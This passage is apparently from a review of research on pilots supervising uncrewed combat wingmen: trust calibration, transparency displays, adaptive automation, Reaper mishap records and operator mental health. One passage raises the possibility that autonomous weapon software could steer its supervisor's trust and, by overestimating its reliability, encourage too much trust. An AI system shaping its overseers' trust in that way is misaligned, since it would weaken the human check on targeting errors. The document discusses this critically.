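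The vest raised average awareness ratings for the drone to 21.5, whether the screens were on or off. Oddly, people wearing the vest with blank screens felt more aware than people who could see their screens but had no vest. However, the vest's signals came straight from the simulator, so its wearers had to interpret the vibrations but not search for hazards. A real sensor would miss some hazards and report others that did not exist. Participants also rated their own awareness, and such ratings tend to reflect confidence more than knowledge. Wang and colleagues had participants report the number, position and order of the hazards, but analysed only the ratings.

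They concluded that the vest improved awareness without adding to workload. Their experiment had less than a 40 percent chance of detecting a workload difference of the size they observed between displays, so it cannot rule out a modest increase. A vibrating vest may still be worth testing in a fighter, where the pilot already has a lot to watch, but these results don't show how many aircraft the pilot could supervise.

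### What simulators leave out

Participants in these experiments were in no physical danger. Xu and colleagues note that pilots may feel less at risk in a simulation, which could make them more willing to leave a drone alone and so lengthen its neglect time. A fighter pilot in combat would also have to cope with fear, physical strain and the threat of a missile hitting their own jet. These demands would probably lengthen interaction time and make it easier to overlook a wingman.

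Jamming is a more basic problem for the fan-out formulas, because they assume that the aircraft are independent and usually need help at different times. The GPS failures in the FleetScape experiment affected individual drones, at a rate of about 0.4 per drone in each session. A real jammer could affect every aircraft in the area at once. If four wingmen each needed 20 seconds of help at the same moment, the last would wait a minute and, at 500 knots, fly about 15 kilometres before the pilot got to it. If the jammer also cut the control link, the pilot could not help any of them.

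Few fighter pilots can take part in experiments, and those who can have operational duties, so researchers often turn to cadets, students and online volunteers. These participants can show that a display is confusing or that attention fades, but they may not know what an experienced pilot would ignore. Pooling results across experiments, as the CCA researchers did, is a sensible way to learn more from a few pilots. It becomes less reliable as the aircraft's software changes, because pilots' ratings of an older version may not accurately predict the workload of a new one.

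## Experiments on trust, transparency and machine teammates

A pilot with several uncrewed wingmen cannot check everything the aircraft report and must decide when to believe them. Trust calibration means relying on an automated system as much as its actual reliability warrants. A pilot who relies on it too much will pass on its mistakes, while one who relies on it too little will reject good advice or redo work that the software had already done properly.

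Suppose the software recommends one of two actions and is right with probability p. The pilot accepts wrong advice with probability a and rejects right advice with probability b. Together they choose wrongly with probability:

(1 − p)a + pb

A pilot who accepts everything has a = 1 and b = 0, so the error rate is 1 − p, the same as the software's alone. This pilot adds no check, although the mission log would record a human decision every time.

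Checking the software's advice can also add errors. If the software is right 90 percent of the time, and the pilot catches half of its mistakes but rejects a tenth of its good advice, then in 100 decisions the pilot will miss 5 mistakes and wrongly reject good advice 9 times. That makes 14 errors, compared with 10 for the software alone. A simple count of errors is too crude for weapons decisions, because an air force might reasonably accept several missed targets to avoid one strike on a civilian vehicle. But the pilot still has to be selective about which advice to reject, rather than distrust the software in general.

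### When most alarms are false

Take an invented example. Software scans 1,000 vehicles on the roads around a town, and 10 of them are hostile. It catches 90 percent of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, so it flags 9 hostile vehicles and 49.5 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged vehicle is hostile is therefore:

9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 0.15

The software still classifies about 95 percent of the vehicles correctly. A pilot who heard that figure in a briefing could easily think that 95 percent of the alarms are right. But a pilot who acted on every alarm would attack about 50 harmless vehicles to hit 9 hostile ones.

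The right amount of trust also depends on where the software is used. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were hostile, the same software would flag 450 hostile vehicles and 25 harmless ones, so 95 percent of its alarms would be right. Pilots who trained in exercises with many hostile vehicles would learn to trust the alarms, and they might still trust them in a town where most alarms are false.

A good second check helps a great deal. If a person examined every flagged vehicle with the same error rates as the software, but made mistakes independently, about 8 hostile and 2.5 harmless vehicles would remain, so 77 percent of the approved targets would be hostile. That independence is hard to achieve, because someone who looks at the same blurred image, with the software's label already on it, will probably make many of the same mistakes, and confirmation bias makes this worse.

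### What the system should show

Transparency is how well a system shows what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Jessie Chen, a US Army researcher, and colleagues turned this into a three-level model in 2014. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, an Australian defence review, traces the model partly to Endsley's account of situation awareness. The levels look like this for a wingman that has found a suspicious vehicle:

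| Level | What the display covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing and what its goal is | It is following a vehicle that it has labelled a missile launcher |
| 2 | Why | The label rests on the vehicle's length and radar reflection, with no infrared image |
| 3 | What it expects, and how uncertain it is | The vehicle will probably reach the town in four minutes, and the label has a 60 percent chance of being right |

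Level 2 gives the pilot a chance to check independently, since a pilot who knows that local buses are about as long as the launcher can discount the label. Bhaskara gives a similar example from Joseph Lyons, who published a different transparency model in 2013. An operator who knows that a robot combines satellite images with ground sensors can take over if an enemy has compromised the sensors.

Lyons also wanted the machine to show what it had detected about the person, such as fatigue. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) similarly extends Chen's model so that information flows both ways. This supports the teammate camp, which argues that a wingman should assess its pilot.

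### Choosing between a machine's plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested whether transparency helps people choose well. Participants gave orders to a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent offered a preferred plan and a backup for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, outside information such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent made the agent's preferred plan the wrong choice.

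Someone who always took the preferred plan would therefore have been right only 62.5 percent of the time. Participants chose more accurately as the display showed more information. They also trusted the agent more and found it easier to use, and their workload and response times did not increase.

This is encouraging, and the design is good because blind acceptance leads to errors. But the agent was equally unreliable at every level of transparency, so the increase in trust is not an improvement in itself. The better choices suggest that people relied on the agent more selectively. They also had information that would expose its mistakes, whereas a pilot whose autonomous wingman has misread its own sensor data may have nothing to compare it with.

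Other experiments agree only in part. Bhaskara reviewed five studies, including Mercado's, and found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance. In some of the work by Julia Wright and colleagues, however, adding still more information made performance worse. Several of the disagreements concern uncertainty:

- Mercado's participants trusted the agent more only once the display included its uncertainty. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, trust rose when the agent showed its reasoning, and adding uncertainty brought no further gain.
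- Mercado's participants found the system more usable with reasoning and uncertainty on the display, whereas Stowers and colleagues found that uncertainty lowered usability ratings.
- Selkowitz and colleagues were the only ones to measure situation awareness. It improved when the agent showed its reasoning and predictions, but not when they added uncertainty as well.

The five studies used different tasks and screens, so they cannot settle how much information to show. Displaying uncertainty causes the most trouble, which is a little worrying because a pilot deciding whether to fire needs to know how doubtful a label is. Designers may need a better way to display uncertainty, but it would be a mistake to leave it out because users dislike it.

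### A synthetic pilot in a human crew

Mercado's agent only gave advice. In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) compared three kinds of team to see what happens when a machine has its own crew position. The project's technical report, *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

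Thirty teams flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and photographed targets in five missions of up to 40 minutes. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew it and a photographer worked the camera. They communicated by text chat. For each target, the navigator had to send the pilot the details, the pilot and photographer had to agree on height and speed, and the photographer had to report whether the picture was good.

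The navigator and photographer were always students new to the task. Ten teams had a third student as pilot, and ten had an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and sharing information at the right time. The other ten had a synthetic pilot, a program that the Air Force Research Laboratory had built on a computer model of human thinking.

| Average | Student pilot | Synthetic pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
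|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (starting from 1,000) | 249 | 293 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (starting from 1,000) | 765 | 608 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 866 | 820 | 939 |
| Teamwork rating (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Status updates within the team | 19.3 | 14.9 | 25.5 |

The teams with a synthetic pilot did about as well overall as the all-student teams, since the 44-point difference was not statistically significant. But they took longer over each target, and the synthetic pilot flew worse than the students. The same program had averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple software partners, which is better than the students managed, so it apparently could fly well enough but had trouble when its partners were people.

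Language was part of the trouble. Cooke and colleagues gave participants message templates and warned them that the pilot might not recognise "haere" as a misspelling of "H-area". Current language models would handle that easily, so this part of the result is out of date.

The finding about volunteered information has probably held up better. Teams with a synthetic pilot exchanged the fewest status updates and repeated their requests the most. Cooke and colleagues concluded that these teams relied more on asking one another for information than on offering it. The evidence is a bit mixed, because the teams with a synthetic pilot asked fewer questions in the first mission (5.5) than the all-student teams did (14.2). The change over time is more telling. By the last mission the all-student teams had cut their questions to 7.4, presumably because members had learned what their teammates needed,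 while the teams with a synthetic pilot still asked 5.8.

For an air force, this matters more than the team scores. If a wingman answers every question correctly but never reports that it has lost its infrared camera, the pilot has to think to ask about it, and a pilot who is busy flying may well not.

The experimenter's teams show how much good communication can achieve, although some of their advantage must come from the experimenter's experience as a pilot. The scores also overstate the synthetic pilot's performance, because it stopped responding to its crew in four of its 50 missions and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates. That is reasonable in a study of teamwork, but an air force considering such a system would want to know about the failures.

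People also behave differently when they merely believe a teammate is a machine. In an earlier experiment in the same project, all the pilots were human, but the researchers told half the teams that theirs was synthetic. Those teams gave the pilot more suggestions, liked the pilot more, and reported less workload in the later missions. Cooke and colleagues thought people might find it hard to give up control to a machine, even one that impresses them.

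### Who decides when control changes hands

Unlike a crew position, which stays with the same teammate for the whole flight, an individual task can pass back and forth between pilot and software. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, studied these handovers with 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flying hours. The aviators did four jobs at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a moving circle on target and balancing fuel tanks. When a computer model estimated that they had too much to do, the software could take over a job, performing it at about 80 percent of the best possible level.

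In the voluntary version, the software suggested a handover by changing the colour of a switch, and the aviator decided. In the forced version, it took over tasks and returned them automatically, and the aviator could not refuse. Vogl and colleagues also varied the display. The transparent version added a panel showing the workload estimate and the handover thresholds, while the opaque version had only the switches. Every aviator spent ten minutes with each of the four combinations.

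| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipation of what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Rating of the automation's performance (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
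| Share of gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

The aviators had a clearly better understanding of the situation when they controlled the handovers, and their radio work was much better. Some of the gain in understanding may be due to memory, because one of the questions was which jobs the software had recently taken over, and people remember their own decisions better than someone else's.

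Vogl and colleagues conclude that the extra panel increased workload, made multitasking less efficient and weakened anticipation, and they recommend opaque displays as the default for demanding flying. But in their averages, multitasking and anticipation were considerably better with the transparent display, and workload ratings hardly differed. They reversed the sign of some scores before analysing them, so a sign error in either the averages or the interpretation would explain the contradiction. Until someone resolves it, the study is no reason to hide a system's reasoning from pilots, and it does not really contradict Mercado's result.

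The advice to let pilots control handovers has better support, but it cannot cover every situation. Vogl and colleagues would let the system force a takeover only in emergencies such as an imminent collision, as the F-16's ground-collision system already does. They also want the system to explain a forced takeover clearly and give the pilot a quick way to take back control.

### Trust in combat aircraft

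*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) used an F-16 simulator, which was much closer to a fighter cockpit than the Army's simulator. The participants were 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience, and they used a tablet to control four CCA. Both researchers work for CAE, the training company that paid for the study.

Each participant flew four missions against enemy air defences. Each mission had five radar signals, some from real targets and some from decoys. The tablet combined the sensor readings from all four CCA into a confidence score for each signal. Under the rules of engagement, a score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also open the readings from each aircraft to check the score. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

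Participants' trust averaged 3.82 on a scale from 1 to 5 in missions where the scores were mostly accurate, and 2.37 in missions where they were mostly misleading. Participants also followed the advice less when it was mostly misleading, but they still identified fewer signals correctly. Their adjustment wasn't enough to make up for the bad advice, even though they could check the data that contradicted it with a few taps.

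A message also told the participants during the mission whether they had hit a radar or a decoy, which is about the best possible feedback for calibrating trust. After a real strike, the pilot may not find out what was in the vehicle until days later, if ever.

Scielzo and Lin suggest that first impressions matter, because trust seemed to depend on how accurate the advice was early in a mission and did not change significantly when the accuracy changed later. This is plausible but far from established. The missions that started with good advice also had mostly good advice overall, so one would expect high average trust even if first impressions had no effect. The published schedule and the results section also give different orders of good and bad advice for two of the four missions.

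In another simulation, experienced fighter pilots watched four CCA for errors and chose one of them for a strike. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, an unreliable aircraft did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the reliable ones, contrary to expectations from earlier research. The pilots' trust was well calibrated if the fault was one that affects a single aircraft, such as a damaged sensor. But if all four aircraft ran the same software and the fault was in that software, the pilots should have trusted all four less.

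Pilots must also decide how closely to watch automation that is flying their own aircraft. Smith and Schnell (2026) studied this in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, with partial funding from the DARPA programme behind the X-62A's AI dogfights. Participants did combat tasks during live manoeuvres while an autonomous agent appeared to be flying, and the researchers tracked where the participants looked. Participants performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload when a system helped them divide their attention between the autonomy and their other work.

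Better performance with less effort is a useful result. The increase in trust is harder to judge, because it is an improvement only if participants had trusted the autonomy too little before. A designer would most want to know whether participants noticed the autonomy's mistakes any sooner.

### Trust ratings and actual reliance

Most of these studies measure trust by asking people to rate how much they trust the machine. Ratings are easy to collect, but an air force cares about what pilots do, which can differ from what their ratings suggest. In the Army experiment, aviators' ratings of the automation hardly changed from one version to another, but they spent much less time watching the automated fuel task when they had agreed to hand it over.

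Vogl and colleagues go too far in treating the reduced watching as a sign of better calibrated trust. The automation was imperfect by design, and someone who stops watching it may have become complacent. Gaze shows how much a person relies on a system, but researchers also need to know whether the person missed anything to judge whether that reliance is appropriate.

Scielzo and Lin found that trust ratings given during a mission did not significantly predict whether people followed the advice. A trust questionnaire after each mission predicted compliance somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.48, so it accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in compliance.

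Even that may overstate how well a rating predicts reliance. Good advice would raise both trust and compliance, so the two would be correlated across missions even if trust had no influence on anyone's decisions. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after learning how their choices had turned out. The same problem affects McNeese, Demir and colleagues' 2019 study. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* had a hidden person play a machine pilot and found that trust was related to team performance. Trust may help a team perform well, but the relationship could also arise because good performance gives a team reason to trust its pilot.

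Researchers have looked for physical signs that could replace questionnaires. Scielzo and Lin fitted participants with wrist sensors, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with the signal and they lost much of the data. The remaining heart-rate readings, all from pilots, differed very slightly around the moments when pilots learned whether they had been right, but this difference could just as well be a reaction to good or bad news.

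Another approach is to predict trust from the machine's performance. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 volunteers supervise a simulated swarm of robots searching for 30 survivors. The volunteers chose how widely the robots spread out, did arithmetic on the side, and reported whenever their trust rose or fell. Slightly simplified, the model is:

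next trust = A × (current trust) + B × (recent performance) + G

Recent performance is the rate at which the swarm has lately been finding survivors, minus its average rate so far. A sets how much trust carries over from one moment to the next, B sets how strongly recent performance changes trust, and G is a constant. The model is "switched" because A, B and G take different values depending on whether performance is above or below average, so trust can fall faster than it rises.

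The researchers sorted people into three groups by their values of A. They called 59 percent ambivalent, 33 percent pessimistic (quick to lose trust and slow to regain it) and 8 percent optimistic. Even in the ambivalent group, the fitted B was 24.2 for below-average performance and 8.9 for above-average performance, so below-average performance affected trust almost three times as strongly as performance equally far above average.

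These groups are a convenient description, but it would be unwise to sort pilots by them. The optimistic group had only about four people. The model probably does not capture what drove trust in the pessimistic group, because B is negative for that group, which would mean that better performance lowered their trust.

Williams and colleagues tested the model by how well it predicted the trust that volunteers reported in a second session. A good fit shows that the model can replace a questionnaire, so it has the same weakness as one. A more direct test would estimate the two rates in the formula at the start of this section: how often a person accepts wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Mercado's experiment and the F-16 study both suit this test because the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong.

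Williams and colleagues hope that an autonomous system will eventually use such a model to guide its supervisor's trust towards an appropriate level. This could help with a search robot that people ignore too readily, but it is much riskier for a weapon system. The supervisor is there to catch the software's mistakes, and software that overestimates its own reliability would encourage the supervisor to trust it too much.

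## Accident records and crew health surveys

Air forces can use accident records, crew surveys and medical files from fleets in service to learn how often crews lose real aircraft and how well they work after months of night shifts. Simulators let researchers score every decision, but a few hours in one cannot provide this information.

### The mishap rate

The US military calls an accident a mishap. The gravest grade, Class A, covers any mishap that kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or costs at least $2.5 million. To compare fleets that fly different amounts, the services divide by flying hours:

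mishap rate = 100,000 × (Class A mishaps) / (flight hours)

In the 2023 fiscal year, the Air Force had 2.91 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flying hours for uncrewed aircraft and 1.18 for crewed ones, according to Air Force Times (2024). Uncrewed aircraft had nine such mishaps, which implies roughly 300,000 flying hours. The uncrewed rate was the highest since 2016, when it reached 3.58, but it was much lower than the service-life averages as of the early 2010s, which were 7.58 for the Predator and 4.58 for the Reaper.

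Mishap rates per flight hour probably understate the Reaper's risk relative to crewed aircraft, because takeoff and landing are risky and an aircraft that stays up all day does few of them. Suppose an uncrewed flight lasts 20 hours and a crewed one lasts 2. In 100,000 hours, the uncrewed fleet makes 5,000 flights and the crewed fleet makes 50,000. The 2023 rates then become 5.8 mishaps per 10,000 flights for uncrewed aircraft and 0.24 for crewed ones. The uncrewed rate is about 25 times the crewed rate per flight, compared with about 2.5 times per hour. Neither comparison shows how much of the difference is due to the crew. For instance, a Reaper has only one engine, so an engine failure that a larger aircraft would survive usually brings it down.

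*A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) gives the Air Force Safety Center's yearly counts for all uncrewed types:

| Year | Class A mishaps, uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 |
| 2019 | 6 |
| 2020 | 6 |
| 2021 | 6 |
| 2022 | 4 |
| 2023 | 9 |
| 2024 | 7 |
| 2025, to early August | 3 |

These numbers are so small that they are weak evidence for the overall increase since 2018 that the article describes. Even if the underlying risk and the flying hours had been the same in 2018 and 2023, the 12 mishaps in those two years would split at least as unevenly as nine to three about 15 percent of the time. These are also the best and worst full years in the table, and choosing the extremes makes a wide gap more likely.

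Newer figures cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft together. In 2025 the Air Force had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade, and its preliminary count of 11 by late May 2026 gave the lowest rate of the decade so far, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*.

### The Reaper's losses, in accidents and in combat

The Safety Center's public figures for the Reaper alone stop at fiscal 2021. For the seven years up to then, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Mishap* gives an average of 7.2 Class A mishaps and nearly 4.6 destroyed aircraft a year. The mishap average looks high because it amounts to about 50 mishaps, yet all uncrewed types together had only 21 in the last four of those years. Reapers alone would have needed nearly ten a year from 2015 to 2017. Since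 every destroyed aircraft counts as a Class A mishap, the true mishap average is probably between 4.6 and 7.2.

Air Force reports going back to 2021 describe 12 Reapers lost in accidents, according to Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet*. Investigators blamed mechanical failure for some and pilot error for others. In December 2024, a coupling between engine and propeller failed over the Mediterranean. The crew worked through checklists for 16 minutes as the aircraft descended towards the sea, then ditched it. The manufacturer suspected a ring with a history of wearing out early, but nobody recovered the wreckage, so investigators could not confirm the cause.

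The US has lost far more Reapers to combat than to accidents in recent years. The Congressional Research Service counted 81 US aircraft lost or damaged in the Iran war (Scanlon, 2026, *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles*), including 45 Reapers (Army Recognition, 2026, *U.S. Military Records 81 Aircraft Lost or Damaged in Iran War*). TechRadar's *Forty-five Reapers lost as Iran's defenses expose a costly weakness* puts this at roughly a quarter of the pre-war fleet. It describes all 45 as destroyed, but the congressional count also includes damaged aircraft. Houthi forces in Yemen had already shot down seven Reapers in spring 2025.

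The safety statistics evidently leave out many combat losses. By late May 2026 they listed 14 Air Force aircraft of all types as destroyed that year, although Task & Purpose had counted at least 16 Reapers downed over Iran by April. Keeping combat losses separate makes sense, since a missile hit is evidence about air defences rather than about how well a crew checked its instruments. But if a Reaper goes silent over hostile territory, investigators may never learn whether a missile, a jammer or a worn part was the cause.

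### Sorting the causes

Most military studies of mishap causes use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. It builds on the psychologist James Reason's model of accidents, in which a crew's error is the last step in a chain of events that may start years earlier in a headquarters or a design office. The system has four levels, and the right-hand column shows what investigators might find at each level after a crew shut down a healthy engine.

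| Level | What it covers | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and rule violations by the crew | The pilot pulled the wrong lever |
| Preconditions | The state of the crew and their surroundings | The pilot was tired, and the levers looked alike |
| Supervision | Planning and oversight by squadron leaders | The schedule paired two inexperienced people |
| Organisational influences | Policy, budgets and purchasing | The service never tried out the layout on crews |

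In *Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations*, Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006) applied the system to 221 US military mishaps from fiscal 1994 to 2003. Human factors in operating the aircraft contributed to 60 percent of them, but the services differed a good deal.

| Service | Mishaps | Share involving operators' human factors | What tended to accompany operator error |
|---|---|---|---|
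| Air Force | 43 | 79% | Control-station technology, and mental factors such as attention |
| Army | 51 | 39% | Organisational processes, attitudes such as overconfidence, poor crew coordination |
| Navy and Marine Corps | 127 | 62% | Organisational processes, supervision, planning, surroundings, technology, mental factors, attitudes |

Air Force operators more often made skill errors, such as mishandling a control, while Army operators more often broke rules. Tvaryanas and colleagues concluded that each service needed its own remedies. That seems right as practical advice, but comparing the services also means comparing their aircraft. The Air Force mainly flew Predators, the Army flew the smaller Hunter and Shadow, and the Navy and Marines flew the Pioneer, which an operator standing outside landed manually. The Navy's long list of factors may also partly reflect its larger number of mishaps,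 because a larger sample reveals more associations.

The study included only flights that went wrong. If every Predator station had a confusing display, the display would appear as a factor in many errors, but crews would also have used it on thousands of safe flights. Estimating how much it raised the risk would require data on those flights too.

In *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008) searched 95 Predator mishaps and lesser safety incidents from 1997 to 2005 for recurring chains of causes. This is a better use of Reason's model than counting errors, because an air force can break a chain at any link. But 95 cases is a small sample for a scheme with dozens of categories that investigators can combine in many ways.

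Civil drone studies using the same system mostly find errors of skill and poor preconditions, with little sign of organisational failure, according to *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*. This may be partly because few investigators interview a company's managers after one person crashes a small drone. The review also cites a study by Joslin that attributed only 13 of 274 US civil incidents and accidents, or 4.7 percent, to poor situation awareness. Because pilots emphasise awareness so much in interviews, the low figure is probably due as much to how the reports were written as to how the pilots flew.

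### Two levers an inch apart

In June 2020 a Reaper's engine stopped during a flight from Syracuse, New York. The pilot had pulled the condition lever, which controls the fuel supply to the engine, apparently meaning to move the flaps. The control station sounded an alarm, and the crew started the emergency procedure for engine failure. The procedure includes pulling the condition lever all the way back, but the pilot pulled the flap lever instead. The extra flap added drag when the aircraft needed to glide, and it hit the ground 21 seconds after the engine failed.

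Alert 5's *MQ-9 crashed because pilot pulled the wrong lever, twice* reports that the two levers were an inch apart, with no labels, colours or guard to distinguish them. The investigators wrote that the levers "could easily be mistaken by an inexperienced, fatigued, or confused crew member". A guard over the fuel lever would protect even tired pilots, who might make the mistake despite a warning to be careful.

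In a crash in Nevada in December 2012, working from a ground station hid the fault from the pilot. Someone had set up the throttle wrongly, so the engine produced reverse thrust whenever the altitude autopilot was off and the lever was anywhere short of full forward. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the pilot did not recognise this. The pilot thought the engine was faulty, turned for home and let the aircraft slow until it stalled. A pilot on board would probably have noticed the propeller suddenly pulling backwards.

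Crews can also miss warnings that the station does give. In 2016 a pilot in Nevada was so absorbed in the checklist for handing over a Reaper that they missed both the visual and audible stall warnings. The sensor operator noticed the stall and spoke up, but the pilot added power without following the recovery procedure, and the aircraft spiralled into the ground, according to the U.S. Air Force investigation.

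Accident reports miss most errors, because crews usually correct their mistakes. Shively and colleagues cite observations that airline pilots make errors fairly often but quickly catch most of them, and suggest that remote pilots may find it harder to do so. If a pilot touches the wrong lever and lets go in time, there is no accident to investigate, and the air force won't learn of the slip unless the crew reports it.

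### Aircraft that land themselves

In 2004, Kevin Williams of the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed the military's accident data, including records for the Army's Hunter and Shadow. A Hunter pilot stood beside the runway and landed the aircraft by eye, with the left and right controls effectively reversed whenever it flew towards them. Pilots' landing errors accounted for 47 percent of the Hunter accidents that involved human factors, and takeoff errors for another 20 percent. The Shadow, which launched from a catapult and landed itself, had no outside pilot to make these errors. Human factors played a part in 21 percent of its accidents, the lowest share of any type he studied.

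The share of accidents caused by human error depends partly on how many accidents have other causes. If an aircraft has 10 accidents from human error and 10 from broken parts, the human share is 50 percent. If another has 10 from human error and 40 from broken parts, the share is 20 percent, though its crews have done no better. The Shadow and the Hunter also differed in size, launching method and much else. A better test would compare accidents per landing for Reapers landed by hand and Reapers that landed themselves. Still, Air Force pilots landed Predators and early Reapers using a nose camera, which caused problems with depth perception and delay, so it seems unlikely that automating landings made them worse.

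Automatic landing removes misjudged flares, late corrections and the swings caused by steering with a delay. New errors tend to occur when control passes between the automation, the control station and the aircraft. In one case Williams described, an Army crew sent a command to stop the engine of a Shadow that had just landed badly. The damaged aircraft never received the command, but it stayed active in the station. When the crew took control of a second Shadow, which was flying normally, the command stopped its engine and the aircraft crashed.

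A border-patrol version of the Reaper crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 after a similar surprise. The pilot's console had frozen, so the pilot switched control to the neighbouring one. The switch changed the function of a lever on that console from adjusting the camera to controlling the engine, and the lever was in the position that cut off the fuel. The checklist required the crew to match the lever positions on the two consoles before switching, but they did not.

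Seventeen years later, an Air Force crew at Kanoya, Japan, fell into much the same trap, as the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes. They had planned an automatic landing, but the Reaper was too high, so the pilot took over and touched down normally by hand. The rest took half a minute:

| Seconds after touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot moves the throttle lever to idle, and the aircraft slows |
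| 3 | The control link drops, and the aircraft sets full power by itself to go around |
| 12 | The aircraft lifts off, with the pilot's lever still at idle |
| 18 | The link returns, and the engine obeys the lever |
| 22 | The aircraft stalls |
| 29 | The pilot pushes the throttle forward and pulls the nose up too steeply |
| 33 | The aircraft hits the runway |

The Air Force lost a $21.5 million aircraft. The standard precaution after a lost link was for the crew who launch and land Reapers to push the throttle lever to match what the aircraft was doing, or to switch off the ground antenna so that the link could not come back. The sensor operator was supposed to check the lever. The investigators blamed the loss of the link and the crew's failure to take these steps.

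That is fair but incomplete, because the design asked a lot of the pilot. The automatic go-around needs nothing from the pilot until the link returns, when the outcome depends on the position of the throttle lever. Industrial control engineers avoid this problem with bumpless transfer, in which the machine keeps its current setting when control changes hands, until the operator's control matches it. The Reaper goes back to the lever settings only if a pilot was flying it by hand when the link dropped. Had it been landing itself, the idle throttle setting would not have taken effect when the link returned. The same question will come up with an autonomous wingman, because its pilot's last order may be minutes old when contact returns.

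The investigators recorded two human factors in this accident, an overlooked warning and over-controlling the aircraft. Officially, an overlooked warning is one that someone perceived and understood correctly but put aside to deal with something more urgent. The recordings suggested that the crew could see the aircraft was going around but did not realise it had entered its lost-link mode, so it is hard to see how they could have understood the warning. No human-factors code covers the throttle logic, so anyone later counting codes in a database would find two crew errors and no problem with the station.

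Hindsight makes this sort of coding easier than it should be. The investigators had nearly a year and knew how the flight ended, while the crew had 15 seconds between losing the link and getting it back, on a deployment where link trouble occurred daily. The investigators reasonably saw that history as a reason to be prepared, but people can also start to pay less attention to warnings when they are frequent and nothing bad follows.

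### Trauma, stress and moral injury

Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators for *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators* (2014) and found that 4.3 percent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That is below the 10 to 18 percent that studies had found among troops returning from deployment, but well above the rate of less than 1 percent in drone operators' medical records.

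In a later survey of 715 operators, Chappelle and colleagues (2019) found that 6.15 percent met the criteria. The rise could easily be due to chance. Both surveys also relied on people who chose to answer, which can bias the results in either direction. If the first survey had gone to 2,000 people and 10 percent of those who did not reply had met the criteria, the true figure would have been about 6.9 percent; if only 1 percent had, it would have been 2.8 percent. People with severe symptoms might welcome an anonymous survey or avoid anything that reminds them of the work, and the replies alone provide no good way to tell which.

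Unlike surveys, medical records do not depend on volunteers. *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Otto and Webber, 2013) compared the records of 709 RPA pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. The study counted new diagnoses and counselling for 12 kinds of mental health problem between late 2003 and the end of 2011. The rate appeared much higher among the RPA pilots, at 25.0 per 1,000 person-years compared with 15.9 for the others.

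Much of the gap between RPA pilots and other pilots disappeared once Otto and Webber allowed for age, deployments, time in service and earlier mental health problems. The adjusted rate among RPA pilots was 1.1 times that of other pilots, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.5. The two groups may well be equally healthy, but the data are also compatible with a rate 50 percent higher among RPA pilots. The study did not cover sensor operators, who keep the camera on a target during and after a strike.

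Pilots have a strong reason to keep their problems out of these records, because a diagnosis can stop them flying. This could explain much of the gap between the medical files and Chappelle's survey. It matters less for Otto and Webber's comparison, which fails only if RPA pilots and other pilots hide their problems at different rates. If both groups hide them equally often, the true rates are higher than the recorded ones, but the ratio between them is the same.

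Questionnaires about post-traumatic stress may also measure the wrong condition. The diagnosis grew largely out of experiences of danger, and an RPA crew in Nevada is not in danger. Crews may instead have moral injury, the lasting distress of having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Its main feelings are guilt, shame and betrayal, and a person can have them without flashbacks or fear. In Chappelle and colleagues' 2019 survey, operators were more likely to meet the trauma criteria if they had repeatedly felt partly responsible for the injury or death of bystanders, which suggests moral injury.

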